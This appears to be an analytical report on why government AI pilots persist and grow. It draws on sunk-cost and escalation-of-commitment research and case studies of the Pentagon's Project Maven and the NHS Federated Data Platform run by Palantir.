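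It is harder to tell whether the military is locked in to using AI models in general, since it could keep using them either because it depends on them or because it is satisfied with them. The Pentagon never tried to do without such models altogether, so nobody has measured the effects of doing so. The staff who went back to Excel in March could still do at least some of their work, but more slowly. To find out how much of its work a department could do without AI, its managers could turn off every model in a few offices for a week and record which tasks fell behind.

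## Why agencies continue after money has been spent

The Pentagon stopped using Claude because its leaders ordered it to. In most pilots, the decision is less dramatic. The results are mediocre, the agency can still afford to stop, and officials must decide whether to pay for the next stage of a project that has already taken a year and several million dollars. Psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1970s under two names. The sunk-cost effect is people's greater tendency to continue something after putting money, time or effort into it. Escalation of commitment is the broader tendency to persist with a failing course of action, and sunk costs are only one of its possible causes.

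### Why past spending should not count

Say an agency has spent $3 million on an AI tool. Finishing it would cost another $1 million, the finished tool would be worth $600,000, and closing the project now would cost $100,000. If the agency continues, it will end up $3.4 million down. If it stops, it will be $3.1 million down, so stopping is better by $300,000. Now change the amount already spent to $30 million. The totals become $30.4 million and $30.1 million, and stopping is still better by $300,000. The agency should continue only if

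value of the finished system − cost to finish > −(cost of stopping)

and past spending is not in the formula, because it is the same on both sides.

Politicians often argue as if money already spent were a reason to continue a project. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote this speech in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* and accept that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but Denton evidently thought the argument would persuade people.

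### What the experiments found

In one of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when another firm started selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money to finish the project. Another 60 students were told that the company had not started such a plane, and were asked whether it should spend its last $1 million on one. Only 10 said yes.

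The comparison is imperfect because the second group may have expected a $1 million plane to be bad. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the price to $10 million for a third group, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But these students had to spend about ten times as much as the first group to get a plane, so neither version matched the first on both remaining cost and quality. Still, the rival's plane was better in every version, so it is hard to see why 85% of the first group wanted to finish theirs.

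Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among people who had already spent money and 34% among those who had not. People with a sunk cost may therefore sincerely believe they are considering only the future, because they have become more optimistic about it.

In the theatre experiment, which used real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who had bought tickets as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the $13 and $8 groups respectively. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

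The evidence for this famous result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither difference would be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test. The people who paid $13 also went to the plays about as rarely as those who paid $8, even though they had spent $5 more. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing.

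Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether people stick with a bad choice because they made it themselves. Staw asked 240 students to act as a financial officer at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others were told that a different officer had chosen. All then saw five years of results, which were good or bad for the chosen division, and split another $20 million between the two. Students gave the chosen division more if they had picked it themselves, by about half a standard deviation. They also gave it more after bad results than after good ones, and gave it the most when they had picked it and its results were bad.

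Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. These are the average amounts that participants gave to the division chosen earlier, out of $20 million:

| Results of the first choice | Participant had made the choice | Someone else had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
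| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Being responsible for the first choice increased later funding for the chosen division by 0.41 standard deviations, nearly as much as in the original study. But participants gave that division less after bad results than after good ones, and responsibility did not have a significantly larger effect when results were bad. Even people who had made the bad choice themselves gave most of the new money to the other division. They cut back too little, which is a milder problem than increasing funding after a failure.

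In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, however, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran a Polish version of Staw's experiment with 365 participants and found no effect of responsibility. They left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their first decision. Officials who sponsor a pilot usually have to justify it in writing, so their position may be closer to that of Staw's students. Dhanda and colleagues also found no effect of responsibility in a different scenario, about a bet on when a bus would arrive.

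*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013. The average sunk-cost effect was 0.50 standard deviations. For decisions about whether to keep funding a project, which are the closest to a pilot, it was 0.44. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had already spent money on a project would be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person who had not about 62% of the time. If past spending had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

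The results varied a lot, and most came from hypothetical scenarios. Only three samples in the project-funding group were made up of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. The effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first and later decisions, so an agency may find it harder to be objective about a two-year pilot than about a two-month one.

A nearly free trial should produce very little monetary sunk-cost effect, since an agency that has paid $1 for ChatGPT has almost nothing to write off. But the agency could still have put a great deal of staff time into the trial, and a senior official may have promised that it would succeed.

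### Commitment before the formal decision

Large public projects provide evidence from real governments, but it is harder to interpret. *Cost Overruns in Large-scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the formal decision to build from the "real decision to build", when the parties have already committed themselves. *Lock-in and its influence on the project performance*, by the same researchers and also about transport projects, calls this lock-in at the decision-making level. They define lock-in as decision-makers' growing commitment to an ineffective course of action. It can happen without any dependence on a supplier and can continue after the formal decision.

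The distinction between an agency's actual decision and its formal approval affects how we measure overruns. If an agency in effect decides to adopt a system when it expects a cost of $10 million, formally approves it at $28 million and finally pays $30 million, its official overrun is 7%, but its overrun against the original estimate is 200%. An auditor who looked only at the formal approval would conclude that the project was well run.

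Cantarelli and colleagues found evidence that lock-in raises costs, but Eliasson (2024) notes in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* that it comes from only two Dutch cases. Eliasson's data cover 292 road and rail investments in Sweden's national plans from 2010 to 2022. Each investment is supposed to pass three government decisions before construction starts. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28% for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead and completion. The Swedish Transport Administration, where Eliasson works, can propose dropping investments whenever the government revises the plan. It usually drops fewer than a handful and often none.

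Most of these projects were probably worth continuing, since their costs changed little. A minority became far more expensive, and Eliasson finds that governments very rarely cancelled those either. Although each project formally required three decisions, Sweden had in practice decided when it first put the project in the plan. Eliasson adds that this weakens the state's negotiating position, because a landowner or town whose cooperation it needs can demand favours once everyone knows the project will go ahead. An AI supplier could similarly charge more if it knew that a minister had already announced the rollout.

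Eliasson also warns against treating overruns as proof of bias. An agency that picks the most promising of ten AI proposals will often be disappointed, even if all ten forecasts were honest, because the proposal that looks best is more likely than the others to have overestimated benefits. A disappointing pilot therefore doesn't show that its sponsor was biased, though expanding it without considering the poor results might.

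Software projects can escalate in much the same way. Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed information-systems auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) and estimated that 30–40% of projects showed some escalation. The survey also covered projects outside government, and auditors looking back at a failure might remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

The best-known government case is the Concorde supersonic airliner, which Britain and France kept funding after its costs had risen and its commercial prospects looked doubtful. Roth and colleagues cite it as an example of decision-makers not wanting to waste what they had spent, but national prestige and the agreement between the two countries could also have kept it going. Governments do sometimes cancel troubled programmes, as the US Army did with its howitzer after the prototype failed.

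### How this could happen in an AI pilot

The experiments described here used students and online volunteers, and the best data on public projects are about roads and railways. None of the studies tested officials deciding whether to continue a government AI pilot, so applying their findings to AI pilots is an inference. However, pilots often have features that would make the problem worse.

The office that sponsors a pilot often reports its results. In the cloud-computing case, TRANSCOM both wanted the software and judged the prototype a success. This arrangement can skew an assessment even if the sponsor hides nothing. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found no sign that people responsible for a failed decision searched selectively for information that supported it. But in two of the experiments, these people judged the information they had found as more favourable to reinvesting, which partly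 explained why they put in more money. A sponsor might therefore report every error a summarising tool made and still describe them all as teething problems.

Such a report is easier to write if officials set the success criteria late. If an agency tests a useless tool on six independent measures, such as speed, accuracy and complaints, and each has a 20% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. An official who chooses the criterion after seeing the results could therefore usually report a success. If the agency had named one measure in advance, the chance would have been 20%. Project Maven's early contracts had no performance measures specific to AI, which left officials largely free to choose the criteria later.

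Agencies may also treat users' enthusiasm as evidence of benefit. Suppose that 20 of the 50 analysts in a trial stop using the tool, and 27 of the remaining 30 say they like it. The sponsor can report 90% satisfaction among users, although only 54% of the original group kept using the tool and liked it. The remaining 30 might also say that the tool saves each of them five hours a week. That would be 150 hours a week, or nearly four full-time jobs, and managers should see more finished files, a shorter backlog or less overtime. If they don't, the analysts may be wrong about the time saved, or they may be using it for better work that nobody is measuring.

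Enthusiasm is still useful evidence. People rarely keep using a tool they hate, and an agency that ignored its analysts would learn less from the trial. But analysts can like a tool without doing more or better work with it, so someone has to measure their work before the agency pays for 2,000 users.

### When continuing is reasonable

An agency may be right to continue a pilot after disappointing results. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), by the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, argues that people who respond to past spending are often behaving rationally, because past spending can be a guide to things that affect the future.

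One reason to continue is that finished work lowers the cost of completion. An AI system that costs $10 million and is worth $6 million is not worth starting. But if the agency has already spent $8 million and can finish for $2 million, it should finish, because the system is worth more than the remaining cost. The $8 million already spent is not a good reason to continue, even if officials cite it.

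An agency that expects to finish a project with one more $2 million payment may find that it needs another $2 million every year, with completion always a year away. Each payment can look sensible by itself, but after four the agency will have spent $8 million more on a $6 million system. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the current estimate of the cost to finish with the one from the previous review. If the agency has spent $2 million since then and the estimate hasn't fallen, reviewers should trust the new estimate much less.

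Stopping can also damage a department's reputation. If it often abandons projects, suppliers may charge more or refuse to build anything that needs a long commitment. These are future consequences, so they belong in the decision. But suppliers with weak products will be the first to take advantage of a department known for never stopping projects. The reputation argument is more convincing if officials can say which suppliers would withdraw and what that would cost. An official's own embarrassment is a personal matter, and the public shouldn't have to pay $2 million to prevent it.

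McAfee and colleagues also point to limited money and time. An agency that has spent $3 million of a $4 million budget may be unable to afford a better system costing $2 million, even if it regrets its choice. It might reasonably finish the worse system, although it should first ask whether it could get more money or do without both systems.

Officials can test their reasons for continuing by imagining that the agency had received the half-finished system as a gift. The system's condition and the costs of finishing it or closing it down would be the same, but nobody in the agency would have chosen it or paid for it. They have a good case for continuing if they would still finish it, but if they would turn it down, they are probably trying to justify the earlier spending. People may not answer honestly about their own projects, so it would help to ask someone from another office who doesn't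 know how much the agency has spent.

### What reduces escalation

If responsibility makes people reluctant to stop, giving the decision to someone else may help. In Dhanda and colleagues' replication, people who had not made the failed choice gave it 17% less money than those who had. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found that it held under some conditions. FORRT's list of attempts to repeat Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records mixed results for a 2022 study of changing who is responsible.

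A new decision-maker may not be very independent. Białek and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it. An official who takes over a pilot from a respected colleague might likewise be more willing to continue it, particularly if the two still work together. The new official will also know less about the system, and so could stop a good project whose benefits are hard to see from outside.

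Setting limits beforehand has better support. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several methods and found that people reduced their commitment if they had set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if they missed it. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Officials who know that a failed pilot will end their careers have a strong reason not to conclude that it failed. An agency could apply both methods by promoting a manager who ran a careful trial and recommended stopping.

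A more modest method is to plan in advance to reconsider. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, had participants form an if-then plan to deliberate when they reached a critical point. In three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two using a game based on poker, participants who made this plan were less likely to stick with a failing course. Such a plan costs an agency almost nothing, but a card game is very different from a meeting where a department's director has to admit a mistake.

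Outside checks have reduced cost overruns in some governments. Eliasson describes research showing that overruns fell sharply in Norway after the government required external quality assurance of initial cost estimates. They also fell in Britain after the government there began basing forecasts on the results of similar past projects. Reducing overruns isn't quite the same as making governments more willing to stop, but an honest early estimate leaves officials with less bad news to explain away later.

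Teaching officials about sunk costs seems less promising. Students who had taken economics courses were no better at ignoring sunk costs in Arkes and Blumer's experiments, and Roth and colleagues found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decision-making. Scheduling more decisions about whether to continue is not enough either, since Sweden had three for each project and still cancelled very few.

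## How a trial's uses, users and budget grow

A pilot can grow between reviews without anyone deciding to expand it, as staff find new uses for the system, other offices ask for accounts, and people stop checking results before acting on them. By the time officials consider expanding the pilot, it may already be several times its original size.

Two large systems have grown in this way over several years. The Pentagon's Project Maven began with software for labelling drone video and now helps the US military identify targets. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) used Palantir's software for emergency work on Covid-19 and later chose a group led by Palantir to run a national data platform. Both cases are well known because the systems grew, so they can't show how often pilots grow.

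### New tasks, new users and new authority

Critics often call this kind of growth function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore contestable, change in what a data-processing system properly does. He argues that people call an expansion creep rather than innovation when it looks like more of the same but gives the system a different kind of job, a change people ought to have debated.

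Scope creep can mean that more people use a tool in the same way without anyone approving it. Function creep requires a change in the tool's purpose, and it can happen even when someone approves every step, if each step looks too small to discuss.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems rather than an exception, because the ability to add functions is one of their core features. This seems right for general-purpose software, since an agency that buys a data platform is partly paying for uses nobody has thought of yet. But an agency that expects new uses has little excuse for not deciding in advance who may approve them.

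A pilot can grow by adding tasks, adding users, or gaining authority, meaning that its output counts for more in a decision. New tasks and users often cost money, so someone in the budget office may notice them, but authority can grow without any extra spending.

Suppose a tool flags 10,000 objects a month in drone video, and 5% of the flags are wrong. Analysts check every flag and catch nine out of ten errors, so 50 of the 500 errors get through. Later the analysts get busier and check only half of the flags. Then 250 errors go unchecked and analysts miss another 25, so 275 get through, more than five times as many. A purchasing review would probably miss this change, because the software, contract and users are the same and testers would still find the tool 95% accurate.

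### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could detect, tag and track objects or people in images from surveillance aircraft, satellites and other sources, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*. The software was meant to help analysts, who had far more video than they could watch.

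Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* recounts that Google then adopted principles against designing AI for weapons, while Maven continued under other contractors, including Palantir. The Pentagon kept the capability after losing a supplier, but this is only weak evidence of capability lock-in, because after one year the military could presumably have gone back to having people watch the video. It continued with the software because it wanted it. When the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Palantir's platform in 2026, it again kept the capability, but by then many more people were using it.

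In 2022, the Pentagon split most of the project between its Chief Digital and AI Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. The geospatial agency's part became a program of record in 2023. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining this information with other military data, was still a prototype two years later, according to Maher (2025) in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*.

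In May 2024 the Defense Department signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or provide a service such as transport. In September, Palantir announced a separate five-year contract, worth up to $99.8 million, that opened the platform to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps.

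The number of users then grew quickly. The geospatial agency's director counted more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than double the number in January. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said there were about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. If these figures all count users the same way, the number doubled about every seven months between May 2025 and September 2026.

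In August 2025, the Marine Corps had a licence that let selected commands use Maven on only one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement dated 1 October 2026 lets all its commands, including the reserves, use Maven on any applicable network. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training event. Terrill says the government owns Maven, which conflicts with Toh and Mullins's account of Palantir's ownership. The need to buy licences suggests that Palantir owns at least the software people log in to.

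Maven also took on new tasks. By September 2026 it supported logistics, military readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's AI chief. The Marine Corps had replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. That probably saves money and spares staff from entering the same data twice, but it raises the cost of leaving, because a department that left Maven would also have to revive or replace those systems.

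Maven's growth in authority is harder to trace. In 2017 its goal was to label what appeared in camera footage. In May 2025 a defence official told DefenseScoop that combatant commands used the platform "to command and control dynamic operations". According to Terrill, officials say the military used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

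If each of the 2,000 targets took an hour of human review, 21 people working at any one time could have reviewed them all in 96 hours. The rate of about one target every three minutes therefore doesn't tell us whether officers made the decisions or simply approved what the software suggested. To find out, we would need to know how often reviewers rejected a target and what evidence they had apart from Maven's. Pentagon policy requires human oversight of decisions to use force, and the department has separate review rules for autonomous weapons. An officer can meet the general oversight requirement while relying on the software much more than an analyst did in 2017.

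### What the higher contract ceiling changed

In May 2025, a year into the $480 million contract, the Pentagon raised the contract's spending ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. Only the permitted maximum rose, although Maher's headline called this a surge in contract spending. An Army official told DefenseScoop that the Army had raised the ceiling because it expected future demand, and added, "No acquisition decisions have been made."

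An Army official correctly said that raising a contract's ceiling doesn't buy anything, but also said that having the contract ready in advance "decreases timelines to get the licenses". After the ceiling was raised, offices that wanted Maven could order it under the existing contract for much longer before anyone had to negotiate another one.

If the department had spent a fifth of the original ceiling, or $96 million, in the first year, it would have had $384 million left for the other four. The new ceiling would have raised that to $1,179 million, enough to spend about $295 million a year, three times the original rate. At that higher rate, the department would have reached the old ceiling after about 16 more months, in September 2026. Officials would then have had to raise the ceiling or arrange a new contract, and they could have reviewed Maven's performance and checked whether another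 company could supply something similar.

Actual spending may have followed a very different path, but a ceiling serves as a review point, intended or not, because someone has to make a decision before spending can exceed it. By raising the ceiling so early, the Pentagon made that decision with one year of evidence instead of perhaps two or three. It could still hold a competition at any time, but ordering more from Palantir had become the easiest option.

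The published totals are a poor guide to actual spending. The two contracts from 2024, with the higher ceiling, allow about $1.37 billion in spending. Palantir also has an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but it covers data and software across the whole service, so it is not a measure of Maven's cost. HigherGov (2026), a website that compiles federal contract data, lists one Maven order from January 2026 with a maximum value of $3.2 million, of which the Army had committed $1.1 million by early May. The Army placed the order without competition because it believed only one company could provide the product. A different Army contracting office issued the $480 million contract, so this order may not count towards the $1.3 billion.

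### What program-of-record status does

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. He wrote in a memo that this would "provide the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop and integrate it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The geospatial agency's part of Maven already had this status, so Feinberg was extending it to the platform the rest of the department used.

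Once a system has its own budget line, its supporters no longer have to keep finding money for it elsewhere, and anyone who wants to stop it has to argue for removing it from the budget. This can greatly affect whether the system continues, even if nobody changes their mind about it.

Suppose three offices must all agree to fund a system each year, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The system has a 51% chance of being funded in any one year, and less than a 4% chance of being funded five years in a row. If the system instead has a budget line that stays unless all three offices agree to remove it, and each still has a 20% chance of opposing the system, the chance of removal is 0.8% a year. The system then has a 96% chance of lasting five years.

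The difference is smaller than it appears, because Congress votes on defence money every year and can cut a programme without the Pentagon's agreement. Still, an official who opposed the system could once stop it by withholding support, but now has to persuade others to act.

A budget line probably also gives a programme defenders. The programme office hires staff whose jobs depend on the programme, commands plan their training around it, and the supplier and its allies in Congress have a specific sum to protect. This is an inference from how budgets generally work, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for Maven. It fits Katz's complaint about the established supporters of older programmes.

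It makes sense to give a useful system this status because commanders can't plan around software that may lose its funding next year, and a supplier is unlikely to invest in features for a customer that might leave. The change could make Maven harder to stop, but it could also make it easier to scrutinise, because Congress can question a programme more easily when its money is in one place than when it is spread across a dozen other accounts.

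The military already used Maven in every combatant command when Feinberg wrote the memo, which makes it less likely that the March decision was a real choice. If he had decided that the platform wasn't worth permanent funding, he would have had to take it away from tens of thousands of people or find another way to keep paying for it. The Pentagon could have considered the same question in 2024, before it opened the platform to every service, when ending it would have affected far fewer users.

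### From Covid-19 work to a national NHS platform

News outlets have widely reported that Palantir charged the NHS £1 for its first Covid-19 data work in 2020. A paid contract followed, which the campaign group Foxglove valued at £23 million and took the government to court over. Foxglove opposes Palantir's role in the NHS. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026), the group calls the arrangements "secret deals" and says it successfully challenged them.

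The NHS went on using Foundry, Palantir's data product, for other work, such as managing Covid-19 and flu vaccinations and stocks of protective equipment, and officials tested further uses in pilots. When they proposed a permanent national system, the Federated Data Platform, these existing uses became part of the argument for it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Federated Data Platform Programme* (2025) summarises the assessment by the department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for the spending. According to that assessment, the platform would replace what Foundry was doing, and two pilots "delivering significant benefits" could not keep expanding without the purchase.

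This was a reasonable argument for buying a platform, but not for choosing Palantir in particular. NHS England held an open tender, and a group of companies led by Palantir won it in November 2023. Palantir had some advantages because NHS staff had used Foundry for about three years and the pilots ran on it, so a rival would have had to move all of that work. Ben Coleman, an MP on the Health and Social Care Committee, said that Palantir "lowballed and got the contract" and that customers then became locked in. NHS England says that many assessors scored the bids against clear criteria. Even if every assessor was fair, a cheap start could have helped Palantir, because by 2023 it had several years of experience with the NHS's data that its rivals lacked.

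Most accounts give the contract's value as up to £330 million over seven years. Martin Wrigley, another MP, put it at nearly £500 million in a debate recorded in Hansard (2026). The two figures may count different things, and neither measures what the NHS has spent. NHS England committed to only three years, from March 2024, with options to add two years, then one, then one more, according to its *Contract explainer*.

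The platform has grown in a more orderly way than Maven, and officials approved much of the growth in tasks and users in advance. The original plan named five uses, including waiting lists, vaccination and supplies, and the contract provided funding for up to 240 NHS organisations. In June 2026, a health minister told MPs that the platform was live in 139 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services.

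NHS England also tried to prevent lock-in. It says it owns the software it commissions and the common data model, which sets out how the NHS describes such things as patients and beds. It can export its data at any time, and its own staff built many of the tools. Critics in the debate disputed this ownership, and Hansard quotes one of them calling the platform "a permanent lock-in". Both sides accept that Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, who runs data for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. A customer who changes banks can take the contents but has to leave behind some of the tools that helped to build them.

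### Why the NHS extended the contract

The contract's first three years end in March 2027. Coleman pointed out that the contract would end then unless the government extended it, although MPs and campaigners often call the date a break clause. On paper, then, keeping Palantir required a decision, unlike keeping a budget line. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* reports that the Commons science committee urged the government in June 2026 to leave in 2027. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, counts two committees that opposed an extension.

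On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years, which he called "a bridge, not the destination". The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take 18 months, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

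The government had left itself very little time to replace Palantir. NHS England's data director, Ayub Bhayat, told the committee in June that he had to give the company notice by December for the contract to end in March 2027. The last procurement had taken more than 15 months. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said that ending a large technology contract and moving to a new one takes one to three years. On that estimate, officials would have had to start by March 2026 at the latest, and possibly in March 2024, the month the contract began. When Coleman asked that month whether a new supplier could be in place on time, Bhayat could not say.

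Foxglove's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. That finding is very likely true, but the government had only four months because it had waited so long to ask.

Foxglove says the contract requires Palantir to support the NHS for up to 24 months after it ends. If that is right, the government could have let the contract expire in March 2027 instead of extending it, and still had time to find a replacement. The support could have lasted until March 2029, the same month the two-year extension ends.

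Thompson explained why officials might have preferred not to switch platforms. The NHS would have to stop developing the current platform while a new one caught up, so patients and staff would wait longer for improvements. An extension lets the NHS keep adding tools and trusts, but it will then have more to move in 2029 than it has now.

The new timetable is also tight. If the procurement starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the NHS will have a supplier in January 2029 and about two months to move before the extension runs out. If it starts in December 2027, it will finish in June 2029, three months too late. The government could then use the 24 months of support or one of the two remaining one-year options, but it could avoid needing either by starting the procurement now.

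An independent evaluation won't help much with these decisions. Imperial College Projects is studying the platform under a £700,000 contract that began in 2026, with findings due in 2029, according to Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026). The study will end two years after the platform's contract could have expired. Unless the researchers publish early results, officials will design the next procurement without the findings. Coleman suspected that whoever chose this schedule had assumed the platform's contract would be extended, but Bhayat denied it.

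### Which steps someone approved

Officials made a recorded decision at most of the major steps in both cases. The missing decisions mainly concern what Maven does and how much people rely on it. Some of Maven's records may be classified, and the table covers only public ones.

| Step | What grew | Known public decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Maven** | | |
| Launch, 2017 | Tasks | Yes |
| Move to the geospatial agency, 2022–23 | Budget | Yes |
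| Two contracts, 2024 | Users | Yes |
| Higher ceiling, May 2025 | Permitted spending | Yes, but not a decision to buy |
| From 20,000 to over 100,000 users, 2025–26 | Users | For some licences, not for the total |
| Logistics, readiness and budgeting, by 2026 | Tasks | Officials described the uses, but no approval is known |
| From labelling video to supporting strikes | Authority | None known |
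| Program-of-record memo, March 2026 | Budget | Yes |
| **NHS** | | |
| Covid-19 work, 2020 | Tasks | Contracts, which the government did not publish at first |
| Pilots on Foundry | Tasks and users | Officials assessed the benefits, but no approval is known |
| National platform, 2023 | Tasks, users and budget | Yes, outline and full business cases |
| More trusts join, 2024–26 | Users | Yes, in the original plan |
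| Two-year extension, November 2026 | Duration | Yes |

An agency normally needs a signed contract to pay a supplier, but no similar rule requires a signature when officers start to trust a list of targets more than they used to. A reviewer who looked only at Maven's contracts would find signatures at every stage and could easily conclude that the department had approved everything the system now does.

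A recorded decision can also come late. The accounting officer for the NHS platform gave final approval on 29 May 2024, about two months after the contract had begun and six months after the award. Officials had first carried out the assessment in March 2023 and had updated it since. But if the officer had found a serious problem in May 2024, the NHS would already have been committed to Palantir for nearly three more years.

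Records can also be wrong. An official assessment of the platform's data protection risks said that NHS staff could have access to a sensitive part of the national system, but omitted outside support staff, who could have it too. The minister told the committee that this was a wording mistake and that nobody's access had changed. Still, an official who relied on the document would have approved narrower access than was actually in place.

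### Did the systems grow because they worked?

Supporters say both systems grew because people found them useful. Mazol said of Maven that "everybody wants this" and that people are keen to sign up once they see what it can do. The number of users doubled after the campaign against Iran began, when commanders presumably cared more about whether a tool worked than about what the department had already spent on it. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2025), a health minister said that uptake of the NHS platform had exceeded expectations. Government assessors rated the programme "Green" in July 2025, a rating only 14% of major programmes received.

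This is a serious argument. If a pilot works, an agency ought to expand it, and a system that nobody liked would probably not have gone from 20,000 users to 100,000 in 16 months. Wartime use is also a much harder test than a demonstration. But the argument would be stronger if supporters could show results as well as use. The number of targets struck measures military activity, not how many of the targets were the right ones or how many the military would have found without Maven.

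Demand is also hard to interpret when the user doesn't pay. Once the Marine Corps has a licence for everybody, a unit can probably open accounts without cutting anything else from its budget, so it may sign up for a tool it would never have bought. Some users also have little choice, since a Marine who has to file a situation report through Maven counts as a user even if the old method was better.

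The same problem came up in the committee's hearing on the NHS. Thompson treated the number of trusts that had signed up as a sign that they wanted or needed the platform. Wrigley replied that they were obliged to use it, because under NHS planning guidance they were to move to it by 2028–29. Bhayat said this was not a mandate and trusts with better tools could keep them, but he also said NHS England had clarified this only after publishing the guidance. A trust that signed up between the guidance and the clarification could have done so because it liked the platform or because it thought it had to.

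Sarah Scobie, a health researcher at the Nuffield Trust think-tank, told MPs that nobody yet knew how much of the improvement in hospitals was due to the platform. Coleman and another MP cited a Financial Times analysis in which one trust accounted for most of the gains and about a third of trusts had got worse. Hennessy added that a trust can shorten its waiting list very quickly by removing people who have died or already had treatment. Removing them is useful, but it doesn't necessarily get anyone else an operation sooner.

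Hennessy's survey of NHS data officers suggests that the platform helped trusts that had relied on spreadsheets and written records, while places like Greater Manchester already had similar tools. He agreed that the trusts without such tools were the most at risk of lock-in. They have no older system of their own to go back to, and they may have few staff who could build one. If the government changes supplier in 2029, these trusts will need the most help to move.

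## How often pilots grow, shrink or end

Maven and the NHS platform grew enormously, but they are among the few well-known cases out of thousands of government trials. If most of the others ended quietly, lock-in can't be the usual result of a pilot, though it could still be a serious problem in some cases. Nobody has counted pilots well enough to show how most of them end. The best figures come from the US Defense Department and cover prototypes of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to AI pilots.

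### Why the Pentagon has no conversion rate

GAO found that the department committed $62.9 billion through OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, including $56.3 billion for prototypes. These dollar amounts don't show what share of prototypes go into production.

The department can identify production OTAs in its contracting database, but it can't reliably identify standard contracts that grew out of prototypes. As a result, production's share of OTA money doesn't show how many prototypes converted. Suppose the department pays for ten prototypes at $9 million each, and one leads to a $10 million production OTA. Production then makes up 10% of the OTA money, but the conversion rate could be anywhere from 10%, if the other nine prototypes led to nothing, to 100%, if they all led to standard contracts.

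Timing also distorts the comparison. The department's yearly OTA spending grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Much of the production money in 2024 probably went to systems whose prototypes started years earlier, when there were far fewer prototypes.

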